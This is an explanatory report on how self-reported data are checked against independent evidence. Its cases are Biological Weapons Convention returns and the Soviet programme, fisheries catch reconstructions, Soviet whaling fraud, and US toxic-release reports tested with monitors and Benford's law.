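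States have usually preferred less confrontational methods. After the 2018 nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, Britain accused Russia of running a secret chemical weapons programme, which Russia denied. Britain invited OPCW experts to take samples in England instead of asking for an inspection in Russia. The experts confirmed which nerve agent the attackers had used, but the samples could not show what Russia had left out of its declaration.

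The possibility of a challenge inspection may deter some cheating, but nobody has a good way to measure that. A government might also break the rules and refuse an inspection, as North Korea did when the IAEA made a similar request.

In Syria, special decisions by the Executive Council already gave inspectors access to some named sites, including the research centre at Barzah. A challenge inspection could have gone further, but the government requesting it would have had to name the right site. Even with the new authorities' help, the OPCW took more than a year to find the bombs.

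## Biological weapons reports compared with open sources and later disclosures

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange yearly returns, known as confidence-building measures, which no inspectors check. Anyone who doubts a return has to compare it with other evidence, such as scientific papers, purchase records or the testimony of defectors. Few people have made such comparisons. The best-documented case is the Soviet Union, which filed returns every year while it ran a large, illegal weapons programme.

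### What states report

Each return covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April. Members last made major changes to the forms in 1991. In 2011 they dropped Form D, which covered contacts between scientists.

| Form | What the state reports |
|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest level of containment |
| A, part 2 | Biological defence research programmes and where they are carried out |
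| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease |
| C | Efforts to encourage scientists to publish their results |
| E | Laws and regulations |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes, back to 1946 |
| G | Plants that make vaccines |

Members adopted the current forms in an annex to a review conference's declaration, printed in the United Nations' *Final Document* (1992), and no parliament had to ratify it. Members originally called the measures "politically binding", and they still disagree about what that means. For *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, most from national delegations. Some thought states must file the forms, while others thought filing was voluntary.

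The treaty opened for signature in 1972 without any system of inspection. Talks on a legally binding protocol began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The treaty therefore has no equivalent of the OPCW, only an Implementation Support Unit whose four staff collect the returns but have no mandate to assess whether they are true. The unit's head told delegates in August 2025 that the returns are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", according to the United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025).

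### How many states file, and who reads the returns

Feakes's *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2023) gives yearly totals from 1987. The totals for 2023 and 2024 come from CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), part of a series of reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie. The 2025 figure comes from the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

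| Years | Returns in each year, in order |
|---|---|
| 1987–1990 | 17, 21, 19, 29 |
| 1991–2000 | 43, 42, 39, 42, 51, 52, 46, 41, 38, 40 |
| 2001–2010 | 41, 41, 35, 43, 52, 58, 66, 63, 67, 71 |
| 2011–2020 | 69, 69, 65, 72, 73, 83, 78, 80, 83, 86 |
| 2021–2024 | 94, 99, 106, 113 |
| 2025 | 108 by 12 September |

States can file late, so totals rise after the year ends. In December 2023, Feakes counted 100 returns for that year, six fewer than the later figure.

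More than half of the members have filed each year since 2021. The number that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, out of 189 members. The support unit attributes the rise largely to its workshops, which have trained 1,888 people from 145 member states since 2022. Donors pay for most of this work, and the unit warned that the gains could be lost if the funding stopped.

These totals count a short general statement without forms the same as a full set of forms, and some governments have sent only the statement. Others send only the forms with new information. States also fill in a cover sheet on which they can mark any form "nothing to declare", and Feakes reports that its entries sometimes don't match the attached forms.

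Any member can read all the returns, but the public can read only those that governments choose to release. Of 104 returns for 2023, 31 were public. In August 2025 the public share was 35 per cent. Some of Shearer's interviewees suspected that certain governments had restricted their returns years ago and never reconsidered.

Few officials who prepare returns seem to read other countries' returns regularly. In late 2024 the support unit polled about 60 people at a workshop for national contact points. Twenty-nine per cent said they never looked at other states' returns, 30 per cent hardly ever did, and 7 per cent (about four people) did so regularly. The poll didn't cover intelligence analysts, who may read the returns more closely.

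### Comparing returns with papers and laboratory lists

Scientific papers list their authors' addresses and usually name the funder. An analyst can search for papers on dangerous microbes, note which laboratories they came from, and check whether the country's return includes those laboratories. Global BioLabs, an academic project, used public sources to map the world's maximum-containment laboratories and counted 51 in operation in 2023. Outsiders can check such a list only against the third of returns that are public.

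A laboratory may be missing from a return because the government did not have to list it. Suppose a country has one laboratory at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment, and 40 at level 3. Part 1 of Form A requires it to list only the level 4 laboratory. An analyst who finds the other 40 in the literature has not shown that the return is incomplete, unless some of them belong to the country's biodefence programme. Governments may also define biodefence differently, with one classing research on an anthrax vaccine as defence and another as public health. The biosafety levels have become less clear since 2020, when the World Health Organization stopped organising its laboratory safety manual around them.

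Many officials who fill in the forms are also new to the job. In the support unit's poll, 42 per cent had worked on returns for only one or two years, and about half said they needed guidance or significant help. In many countries, the contact point has no legal power to make laboratories or other ministries answer.

Shearer's interviewees blamed inaccurate returns partly on these problems and partly on deliberate omission, which they suspected in certain countries. The study recorded opinions without checking returns against other records, so it can't show how common either cause is. Interviewees also thought governments seldom report anything incriminating or anything that isn't already available elsewhere. If so, a return's agreement with the scientific literature is weak evidence of honesty, because both contain only what the government was willing to make public.

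Small groups of states have tried checking returns in person. In 2015 Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands assessed one another's Forms A and E in writing, met to clear up questions and visited five facilities, according to UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024). A visit can reveal a badly completed form, but these governments were friendly and had invited one another, and a state with something to hide can decline to take part.

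*The New York Times* reported in September 2001 that American agencies had secretly run several biodefence projects. Arms control specialists complained that the United States had left these projects out of its returns. American officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal. But part 2 of Form A covers defensive work, so the omission is more likely due to secrecy than to an unclear question.

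### Iraq's purchases

Purchase records were decisive in Iraq, which had to declare its weapons programmes to UN inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War but denied having made biological weapons. The inspectors learned from foreign suppliers that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of culture medium, a nutrient that hospitals use to grow bacteria from patients' samples. They estimated that Iraq's hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have lasted almost 200 years.

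Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of bacterial growth medium. In July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents, and the next month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted that it had put them into weapons.

The discrepancy was far too large to be a clerical error. However, the inspectors had UN Security Council authority when they asked suppliers for records. The Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody such authority, and its yearly forms do not cover purchases.

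### The Soviet returns

The Soviet Union was one of the 17 states that filed in 1987, the first year. Russia, counting the Soviet returns, is one of only nine states that filed every year from then until 2023. A perfect filing record is therefore weak evidence of a state's honesty.

The early Soviet returns listed laboratories, including some run by the defence ministry, but did not disclose the weapons programme. The forms at that time covered laboratories, outbreaks, publications and scientific contacts. A government could give a laboratory's correct name and address and still conceal its purpose.

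Western governments already had suspicions. In a now declassified report written while the programme was still running, the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged it too large to be justified by protective or peaceful purposes. Much better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and revealed that Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, was doing weapons research. Pasechnik had directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, according to slides on the Soviet programme from the University of Maryland (2013).

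The British and American ambassadors confronted the Soviet leadership in May 1990, and in January 1991 experts from both countries visited four Biopreparat sites. David Kelly, a British team member, later wrote that officials had kept the visitors out of some areas by claiming quarantine rules applied. Officially, the only Soviet stock of smallpox virus was in Moscow, but technicians at Koltsovo in Siberia mentioned research on smallpox, which their superiors then denied.

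President Boris Yeltsin banned the work in April 1992. The newspaper *Izvestiya* ran a headline stating that work "Was Under Way And We Were Deceived", according to CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*. That autumn Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the United States and described the programme in much more detail. Defectors may exaggerate, and specialists have questioned some of his claims, but the visits and Yeltsin's decree support his central claim that the programme existed.

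Scientists also tested an older official statement. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The security service had taken the hospital records, so Matthew Meselson and colleagues interviewed survivors and relatives and plotted where the victims had been during the day. In 1994 they reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from a military laboratory, and that farm animals had died farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction shortly before people fell ill. An escape from the laboratory would explain this pattern better than contaminated meat, which would not produce it. Yeltsin had already blamed the military in 1992.

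### The 1992 statement and what remains disputed

Form F, introduced in 1992, covers past programmes. Russia used it to acknowledge an offensive programme that had run from 1946 to March 1992. The Soviet Union had belonged to the treaty since 1975, so Russia was admitting a violation. But it gave few details, and the American and British governments considered the account incomplete.

In September 1992 the three countries agreed to let one another visit their biological sites. They visited civilian sites in 1993 and 1994. The arrangement then broke down, partly over access to military sites, and foreign experts have never inspected Russia's main military biological laboratories.

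Nobody outside Russia can therefore confirm that the whole programme ended. Since 2021 the US government has said that Russia has an offensive programme. Russia denies having any stockpile or doing illegal work, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. In 2024 *The Washington Post* published satellite pictures of large new buildings at the military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow. An analyst could compare such pictures with Russia's return to check whether a laboratory has grown, but they can't show what its staff are working on.

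### Are the returns worth having?

Supporters value the returns because they can question a government about its statements when new evidence appears. Switzerland has suggested turning some of the forms into legally binding declarations. Several delegations also told Shearer and colleagues that preparing a return had taught them about laboratories and laws in their own country, a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone else reading the return.

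Shearer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the measures have had no meaningful effect on confidence in compliance. Guthrie reports broad agreement that the returns contain too little detail to judge compliance. Critics can also point to the Soviet case, because regular, orderly returns can reassure other governments without giving them any evidence. Western governments learned of the deception from Pasechnik, not from the returns, and his account would have been just as damaging if the Soviet Union had never filed any.

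Questions about returns can also serve political ends. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories, and the UN Security Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation. Russia now wants a new form for reporting military biological work in other countries. Several of Shearer's interviewees considered the proposal politically motivated, and one said the information would be interesting if someone else had asked for it.

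For returns to become more useful, someone would have to follow them up. In the support unit's poll, 77 per cent of respondents saw value in discussing returns collectively. Most of the experts who raised the idea of follow-up questions with Shearer wanted them to be friendly, because they feared that anything resembling an audit would discourage states from filing.

### Talks on verification in late 2026

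A working group open to all members has been negotiating ways to strengthen the treaty since 2023. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 per cent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The agreed text included the whole section on confidence-building measures.

Verification has been harder. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a consensus that the 2027 review conference should set up another group to discuss verification. But the United States wanted that group to consider only the bans on developing and keeping weapons and the duty to destroy them, while many delegations wanted a wider scope. In August the United States also questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. Delegates settled most but not all of the remaining wording on what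 the new group may discuss.

The working group's final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. It decides by consensus, so one country can block the report, and then even the passages already agreed would not be binding. Russia and Iran have raised the most objections in recent sessions. Procedural disputes have already halted other business. CBW Events (2025) reported that the members' yearly meeting in December 2025 could not adopt a programme of work, and that a dozen or so delegations spoke but none explicitly backed Russia's position.

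Adopting the report would not create an inspectorate, because the new group would only discuss what verification might involve. The working group's chair has warned that any decision the 2027 conference cannot put into effect immediately may have to wait until the next conference, in 2032.

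## Fish and whale catches recalculated from independent records

Researchers who doubt a country's fisheries statistics cannot weigh past catches again, so they recalculate them from other records, such as household surveys, lists of boats and studies of single villages. Their results suggest that most countries underreport their catches, and that China for years overreported the catch from its own waters. Fisheries scientists still argue about these estimates. The evidence on Soviet whaling is much firmer, because the whalers secretly kept accurate records while their government sent false ones abroad.

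### How researchers reconstruct a catch

FAO keeps the only worldwide catch statistics and generally has to accept what governments send. If a government has no figure for a fishery, the gap tends to become a zero in the database. Pauly and Zeller (2016), in *Catch reconstructions reveal that global marine fisheries catches are higher than reported*, argue that zero is a bad estimate for a fishery known to exist. Researchers can make a better estimate from other evidence, such as how much seafood a village eats or how much fuel its boats burn. Pauly and Zeller's project, Sea Around Us, spent a decade working with local experts to reconstruct catches from 1950 to 2010 for all the world's maritime countries. Each reconstruction drew on an average of about 35 publications.

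Suppose an island state told FAO that it caught 12,000 tonnes of fish in 1990. To find what that figure leaves out, the researchers divide fishing into four sectors: industrial, artisanal (small-scale crews who sell most of their catch), subsistence (people who eat what they catch) and recreational. They also look for discards, the fish that crews throw overboard. They can often find gaps by checking which species were reported. If a country surrounded by coral reefs reports no reef fish, its officials have probably overlooked the people who catch them. In the island state's case, the official figure leaves out subsistence fishing and discards.

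The next step is to find anchor points, which are estimates for one sector in a particular year. A household survey found that coastal villagers caught 30 kg per person in 1980, and another found 20 kg in 2000. Nobody did a survey in 1990, so the researchers draw a straight line between the two points and read off 25 kg. About 200,000 people lived on the coast that year:

subsistence catch = 200,000 × 25 kg = 5,000 tonnes

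Observers on a few shrimp trawlers once recorded that crews discarded 3 tonnes of fish for every tonne of shrimp they kept. The country landed 1,000 tonnes of shrimp in 1990, which implies 3,000 tonnes of discards. So:

total catch = 12,000 + 5,000 + 3,000 = 20,000 tonnes

Finally, the researchers score the evidence for each sector from "very low" to "very high" quality. The scale has no middle score, so they can't avoid choosing. Each score stands for a percentage of uncertainty. Say these are 10 per cent for the official figure, 50 per cent for subsistence fishing and 30 per cent for discards:

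uncertainty = 1,200 + 2,500 + 900 = 4,600 tonnes, or 23 per cent

The catch was therefore between 15,400 and 24,600 tonnes, and even the lower figure is well above the official one. But the percentages are the researchers' judgement of their evidence, not a margin of error calculated from a sample. If the 1980 survey covered a village with unusually good fishing, the subsistence figure could be too high by more than the range allows. Pauly and Zeller know of this risk and say they scale up local studies very conservatively.

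The project needed a different method for illegal fishing by foreign boats. For about two dozen countries, mainly in West Africa, it could estimate how many boats were fishing illegally and multiply that number by a typical catch per boat.

Some anchor points are also self-reports. *Combining Telephone Surveys and Fishing Catches Self-Report*, a study of recreational sea bass fishing in France, relied partly on what anglers said they had caught. Anglers may forget or exaggerate, but they have less reason to mislead a researcher than an official with a production target has to mislead a superior.

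### China's rising catches

China's reported catch rose steeply from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. Reg Watson and Daniel Pauly of the University of British Columbia tested the figures by comparing China's waters with similar waters elsewhere. They divided the sea into cells half a degree across and spread each country's reported catch over them, according to where each species lives and which fleets may fish there. They then worked out how the catch in a cell usually depends on conditions such as depth and the growth of the tiny plants at the bottom of the food chain.

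The reported catches made the seas off China look almost as productive as those off Peru, where cold, nutrient-rich water feeds enormous shoals of anchovy. In places they exceeded the model's prediction by as much as 10 tonnes per square kilometre a year, according to the study's background report, *The Marine Fisheries of China* (Watson, Pang and Pauly, 2001). China reported 10.1 million tonnes for 1999, while the model predicted 5.5 million, according to The Irish Times' *Something fishy about the figures*. FAO's statistics had shown the world catch growing slowly, but after the correction for China and a few smaller corrections, the figures showed it falling since 1988.

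A model cannot prove that a figure is false, because Chinese crews might have fished differently from everyone else. They had switched from large predators to smaller fish lower in the food chain. Only about a tenth of the food energy passes from one level of the chain to the next, so such a switch can increase a catch up to tenfold. Watson and colleagues allowed for this and found that reported catches had still grown too fast, unless the boats had also moved to new grounds, and the researchers knew of only limited catches from such grounds. The record for the large yellow croaker also looked odd. An earlier study had found that overfishing had severely depleted the species by the late 1970s, yet its reported catch began to climb steadily in the mid-1980s.

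Local officials had a motive to exaggerate because they compiled the production figures that their superiors used to decide whom to promote. Each level of government added up the totals from the level below. Random mistakes would partly cancel out in such a sum, but these exaggerations would not, because officials everywhere gained from higher numbers. A national agricultural survey in 1997 showed that the previous year's poultry figures were also far too high, and the government corrected them. Inspectors found about 60,000 breaches of the statistics law that year, 57 per cent of which involved misreported or altered data.

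Yang, a Chinese official, rejected the study, saying that fishing was too small a part of the economy for anyone to bother exaggerating catches. But Associated Press (2001) pointed out that a spokesman for Yang's own ministry had contradicted this a month earlier, saying that local officials had earned promotions for increased catches until about two years before. The spokesman's statement confirms the motive but not the size of the error, which still depends on the model. FAO did not dismiss the problem. Richard Grainger, the head of its fisheries data unit, was in China helping to improve the statistics when Science News reached him for comment for its article *Fishy data hid decline in global catch*.

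China's central government announced a "zero growth" policy for fish catches in 1998, partly to stop rewarding officials for inflated figures. China then reported the same tonnage three years in a row (Newsweek 2002). Real catches vary with the weather and the number of fish, so the unchanging total suggests that officials were now matching their figures to the new target.

Later work found that China, by contrast, under-reported the catch of its distant-water fleet, which fishes off other countries' coasts. Pauly and colleagues estimated that the fleet caught up to 4.6 million tonnes a year from 2000 to 2011, while China reported 368,000 tonnes, according to UBC News' *Nations negotiate fishing in Arctic high seas* (2016). Over-reporting at home can therefore offset under-reporting abroad and leave the national total roughly right.

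### The world catch

Pauly and Zeller applied the same kind of reconstruction to every country and estimated a total world catch since 1950 that is 53 per cent higher than FAO's official figure. In the official data, the annual catch peaked at 86 million tonnes in 1996 and fell to about 77 million by 2010. Pauly and Zeller put the 1996 peak at 130 million tonnes and found that the catch then fell much faster, by an average of 1.22 million tonnes a year compared with 0.38 million in FAO's data.

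The table gives their estimates by sector. The industrial and artisanal figures are for 2010, and the subsistence and discard figures are averages for 2000–2010.

| Sector | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Industrial landings | 73 |
| Artisanal | 22 |
| Subsistence | 3.8 |
| Recreational | just under 1 |
| Discards | 10.3 |
| **Total** | **about 110** |
| **Official total for 2010** | **about 77** |

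### What the critics dispute

FAO staff and other fisheries scientists object, among other things, that FAO's database covers only landings, so a government that leaves out its discards has filled in the form correctly. On this view, about 10 million of the 33 million tonnes separating the two totals are not misreporting. Pauly and Zeller reply that catch databases should include discards because anyone judging the state of a fishery needs to know about them. FAO had commissioned two worldwide estimates of discards but did not add them to its database. This part of the dispute is about whether "catch" should include discards, so better data would not settle it.

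Few experts deny that people landed some of the other 23 million tonnes or so without their governments reporting it. FAO acknowledges that its data are too low, and Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington, a prominent critic of the 2016 study, agreed that the data under-represent small-scale and illegal catches. According to World Fishing, Hilborn and other scientists objected that the study revealed nothing really new about the world catch or about fish stocks.

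The amount of unreported catch is harder to establish, because some estimates interpolate linearly between a few surveys taken decades apart. Pauly and Zeller reply that most official figures are also estimates scaled up from samples, and that governments publish them without stating any uncertainty. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats official figures as measurements, but it doesn't make estimates based on so few surveys more reliable. The reconstructions are least certain for subsistence fishing, small countries and the early decades.

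National reports are easier to test for forests than for fish. Pauly and Zeller cite a comparison in which governments' reports to FAO implied that the rate of forest loss had nearly halved, while satellite images and careful sampling showed that it had doubled. Satellites cannot count the fish villagers catch, so researchers have no equally independent check on the reconstructed catch.

The two sides also disagree about the trend. FAO described catches since the 1990s as fairly stable, while the reconstructed figures show a decline. Most of that decline comes from industrial fishing, which has the best records, so it is less likely to be a product of the straight lines than if it came mainly from subsistence fishing. Industrial landings fell from 87 million tonnes in 2000 to 73 million in 2010, while the less well-documented artisanal catch grew. But the industrial figures also include estimates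 of unreported catch, so the exact rate of decline is uncertain.

Better reporting can hide such a decline. If the island state in the example above starts counting its villagers' catch in 2001, its official total will jump by thousands of tonnes although nobody has caught more fish. This happened in Mozambique, where a new reporting scheme raised the official small-scale catch by 800 per cent between 2003 and 2004, as Zeller explained in The Maritime Executive's *Global fisheries catch declining despite statistics*. Mozambique did not correct its earlier figures. Pauly and Zeller argued in a further study, summarised by Saving Seafood (2018), that many such improvements had made the world catch look stable. Governments could avoid the problem by revising past years' figures whenever they change their methods.

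Other critics questioned whether a falling catch means there are fewer fish. In Towers's article *Global Fish Catch Study is Flawed, say Scientists and Industry*, scientists pointed out that a country that stops landing cod may still have plenty of cod in the sea. Catches also fall when governments cut quotas to let fish recover. Pauly and Zeller tested that explanation by leaving out the United States, north-western Europe, Australia and New Zealand, where quotas are common. The catch of the remaining countries still fell by 1.01 million tonnes a year. Quotas in the excluded places therefore explain little of the decline, but only surveys of the fish themselves can show how many are left.

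FAO staff defended their statistics in the journal *Marine Policy* in 2017, and Pauly and Zeller answered them the same year in *The best catch data that can possibly be*. Other researchers have used the reconstructed figures when unreported fishing matters to their question. *Global fishing patterns amplify human exposures to methylmercury*, for example, used them to estimate how much mercury people absorb from seafood. Mauritania and Guinea-Bissau also began collecting official data on recreational fishing largely because of the reconstructions.

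### The Soviet Union's secret whale records

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which governments set up under a 1946 treaty, limited how many whales could be killed each season and banned the killing of some species. Members had to report the number, species, sex and length of the whales they killed. In November 1993 Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Yeltsin, revealed that Soviet reports had been false for decades.

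Researchers have since replaced most of the false figures with true ones. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, give these totals for the whole period of Soviet whaling after the Second World War:

| | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| **Antarctic, all species** | **185,768** | **338,336** |
| Humpback whales | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whales | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin whales | 52,931 | 44,960 |
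| **North Pacific, all species** | **169,615** | **194,177** |
| Sperm whales | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| **Both oceans** | **355,383** | **532,513** |

The Soviet Union left about 177,000 whales, a third of those it killed, out of its catch reports. That figure is the difference between the actual and reported totals, and it slightly understates the fraud because the reports also included whales that nobody had caught. In the Antarctic, officials omitted at least 160,000 whales and invented at least 8,000, mostly fin whales.

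Officials could use the fictitious fin whale catches to account for oil and meat from protected whales, because fleets could legally hunt fin whales for much of the period.

### How the fraud worked

*Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) uses secret industry reports and interviews with former whalers and biologists to reconstruct how the system worked. State planners gave each fleet production targets. Crews earned a 25 per cent bonus for meeting a target and 60 per cent for beating it by a fifth, and planners often based the next year's target on what the fleet had just achieved. The fleets could not meet these targets by hunting legally, as inspectors on one ship wrote in a secret report in 1967.

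Aboard ship, biologists and whalers recorded each animal accurately, partly because scientists needed the data to predict where to find whales. Daily or weekly, an inspector and an official called the Engineer of Whaling "cleaned" a copy for foreign use. They deleted calves, nursing mothers and undersized animals, and either deleted protected species or relabeled them as legal ones. They left in a few violations to make the record look realistic. The fisheries ministry in Moscow then combined the fleets' figures and sent the false total to the office that kept the IWC's statistics.

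Each fleet carried a national inspector, as the IWC required. But the ministry that ran the whaling industry paid the inspector, whose duties included helping the fleet meet its targets. In 1968, inspectors on one fleet recorded 869 illegal kills and issued 91 fines.

Officials were supposed to burn the individual whale records after a few months, but Dmitriy Tormosov, a biologist, secretly kept more than 57,000 of them, covering 15 years of one fleet's catches. These records and the surviving secret reports are far clearer evidence of deliberate misreporting than comparisons between countries usually provide, because they show that the officials who wrote the false figures also had the true ones.

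Even the secret files need checking against one another. One fleet's scientific report for 1968 lists 133 bowhead whales, a protected species, while its production report lists none and gives more fin and sei whales. The totals have also changed as researchers have found new files. In 2011 Ivashchenko and colleagues estimated that at least 30,000 of the whales killed in the North Pacific were taken illegally. In *Soviet whaling in the North Pacific*, Ivashchenko, Brownell and Clapham (2013) used newly found reports to put the Soviet Union's total catch there at no fewer than 190,183 whales.

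### Warning signs before 1993

Other whaling nations suspected some of this at the time. In 1959–61 two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks in the Antarctic, and whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand soon had to close for lack of whales. The Soviets also reported finding two metal tags, which scientists had fired into humpbacks, in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Three independent experts who assessed Antarctic whale stocks for the IWC in the early 1960s found the Soviet data so inconsistent that they ignored most of it.

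But governments did not raise the matter formally. The treaty had no procedure for reporting another country's violations, and Norwegian officials feared that an accusation would drive the Soviet Union out. None of these clues showed how large the fraud was.

The false data also led the IWC to make a harmful rule. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of female sperm whales but reported them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift the catch towards the smaller females, which were already the more depleted sex.

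### What international observers changed

Norway proposed in the mid-1950s that whaling ships should carry observers from other countries, but the scheme began only in 1972. Soviet delegates first refused to discuss it while some whaling nations were outside the treaty, then demanded a new division of quotas before they would accept it. A secret Soviet report from 1961 explains their reluctance. It estimated that 60 per cent of the whales Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken against the rules, and that the fleets would have to give up these catches once observers arrived.

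Large-scale illegal whaling stopped after 1972, according to Ivashchenko and Clapham. Observers were probably a large part of the reason, since even Soviet officials had expected them to make a difference. But whales were also scarcer by then, and most of the Soviet whaling fleets were broken up or converted over the following decade.

Some cheating continued on at least one Soviet fleet. Its crew killed three minke whales and recorded them as two larger ones, so the count stayed within the quota and the records still accounted for the meat. The observers on Soviet ships came from the Japanese whaling industry, and Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Officers sometimes invited the observers to a cabin for food and vodka while the crew brought illegal whales aboard. Soviet observers sailed with Japanese fleets in return, so each country had a reason to overlook the other's violations. Japanese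 coastal stations also falsified their catch records until at least 1987.

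## Company pollution reports compared with monitors and statistical tests

Soviet whaling officials falsified accurate records before sending them abroad. In other industries, the figures may already be wrong when firms give them to their government. Researchers who tested firms' figures for toxic chemicals, sulfur dioxide and carbon dioxide found errors in all three, but found good evidence of cheating only in some cases.

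### The US Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress required factories to tell the public which toxic chemicals they release. The EPA publishes the reports in the Toxics Release Inventory, which covers more than 700 chemicals.

*Toxic chemical release forms* (2011), a section of the U.S. Code, requires a plant to report if it has at least 10 full-time employees, belongs to a covered industry and handles enough of a listed chemical in a year. The usual threshold is 25,000 pounds (11 tonnes) for a chemical the plant makes or processes and 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) for one it uses in some other way. By 1 July, the plant must state how much of the chemical went into the air, water and land the year before. A senior official signs a statement that the report is accurate and complete.

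The reporting thresholds depend on how much of a chemical a plant handles, not how much it releases. A workshop that uses 9,000 pounds of solvent and lets it all evaporate does not have to report, while a refinery that handles thousands of tonnes and leaks very little must.

The inventory does not require plants to measure their emissions. A plant may use readings it already takes under other laws, and where it has none it may give "reasonable estimates". Chemicals can escape from thousands of valves, joints and tanks, and measuring them all would be expensive, so engineers often multiply the plant's output by a standard emission factor. If the factor is 0.5 kg of solvent lost per tonne processed, a plant that processes 10,000 tonnes reports 5 tonnes of emissions. If worn seals have raised the true loss to 2 kg per tonne, the plant releases 20 tonnes and still reports 5. If the engineers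 later switch to a factor of 0.3 kg, the reported figure drops by 40 per cent although nothing at the plant has changed.

A plant that breaks the rules can owe a penalty for each day of each violation, under the *Compliance and enforcement* section of the Code of Federal Regulations. The maximum is now $71,545, according to the table *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation* in the code's online edition, the eCFR. But a plant can file a reasonable estimate that is badly wrong without breaking the law. Long, Stretesky and colleagues (2023) note in *Validity and Self-Reported Data* that in one year fewer than 2 per cent of the EPA's environmental compliance cases concerned reports to the inventory. Many of those cases were about plants that had filed nothing, rather than the accuracy of filed figures.

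### Reported falls and nearby monitors

Firms' reports to the US Toxics Release Inventory showed air emissions falling by 48 per cent during the 1990s. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared readings from more than 5,000 EPA monitoring stations with the releases of 12 pollutants reported by plants within 50 km. The monitors did not always show reductions as large as those the firms reported.

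Monitor readings can differ from company reports even when the reports are accurate, because a monitor also picks up car exhaust and pollution from plants too small to report. Suppose reporting plants supply 40 per cent of a chemical in the air around a monitor. If they halve their releases and nothing else changes, the reading falls by only 20 per cent. An analyst who expected a 50 per cent drop would wrongly suspect the plants of misreporting.

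Using thousands of monitors helps because local variations in wind and traffic partly average out. Comparing the readings with company reports can therefore cast doubt on an industry's reported progress, especially for a chemical with few other sources. The comparison usually can't identify the plant at fault, because several plants may be within 50 km of the same monitor.

Firms have a motive to underreport their emissions, since inspectors and the public can see the figures. Long and colleagues cite research in which a company's reported emissions fell along with its share price. Embarrassed managers may have changed their reports, but a company with falling sales may also produce less and therefore pollute less.

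Petrochemical plants are especially hard to assess. *Who's Counting*, a report by the Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, cites studies by the Texas environment agency and argues that the inventory greatly understates the industry's air pollution. This could happen through flares, the flames that burn off waste gas. If a plant sends 1,000 tonnes of gas to a flare and assumes that the flame destroys 98 per cent, it will report 20 tonnes of emissions. If the flame actually destroys 93 per cent, 70 tonnes escape. The plant's report then leaves out more than two-thirds of the pollution, though the engineer may have chosen the 98 per cent figure in good faith.

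### What first digits can reveal

De Marchi and Hamilton also used a test that needs no instruments. In many large collections of figures, far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb described the pattern in 1881, and the physicist Frank Benford rediscovered it in 1938. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers whose first digit is d:

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

For d = 1, this is log10(2), or 30.1 per cent.

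| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share (%) | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

Steady growth shows why low first digits are more common. A quantity that grows by 10 per cent a year begins with 1 for more than seven years as it rises from 100 to 200, but begins with 9 for only about 13 months as it rises from 900 to 1,000. The law works best for figures that range from very small to very large, as chemical releases do. It fails for adults' heights in centimetres, nearly all of which begin with 1.

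Suppose 1,000 plants report their releases of a chemical, and 120 of the figures begin with 5 instead of the expected 79. To see whether chance could explain this, a statistician calculates:

z = (|observed share − expected share| − 1/2N) ÷ √(expected share × (1 − expected share) ÷ N)

N is the number of reports, and z is about 4.7. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only a few times in a million.

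Something other than chance has affected the figures, but it need not be fraud. An engineer who estimates a release at 480 pounds may write 500, and one who has no idea may guess 500 too. The reporting form can also distort the figures. For releases below 1,000 pounds, plants have been able to tick a range instead of giving a number, and the EPA then enters the middle of the range, such as 250 or 750.

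De Marchi and Hamilton tested firms' reports against Benford's law, under which each first digit from 1 to 9 is rarer than the one before. They expected a similar pattern in the reports only for chemicals whose monitor readings showed it. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not follow the pattern, and De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. That conclusion is reasonable, but the digits cannot show whether the plants reported too much or too little.

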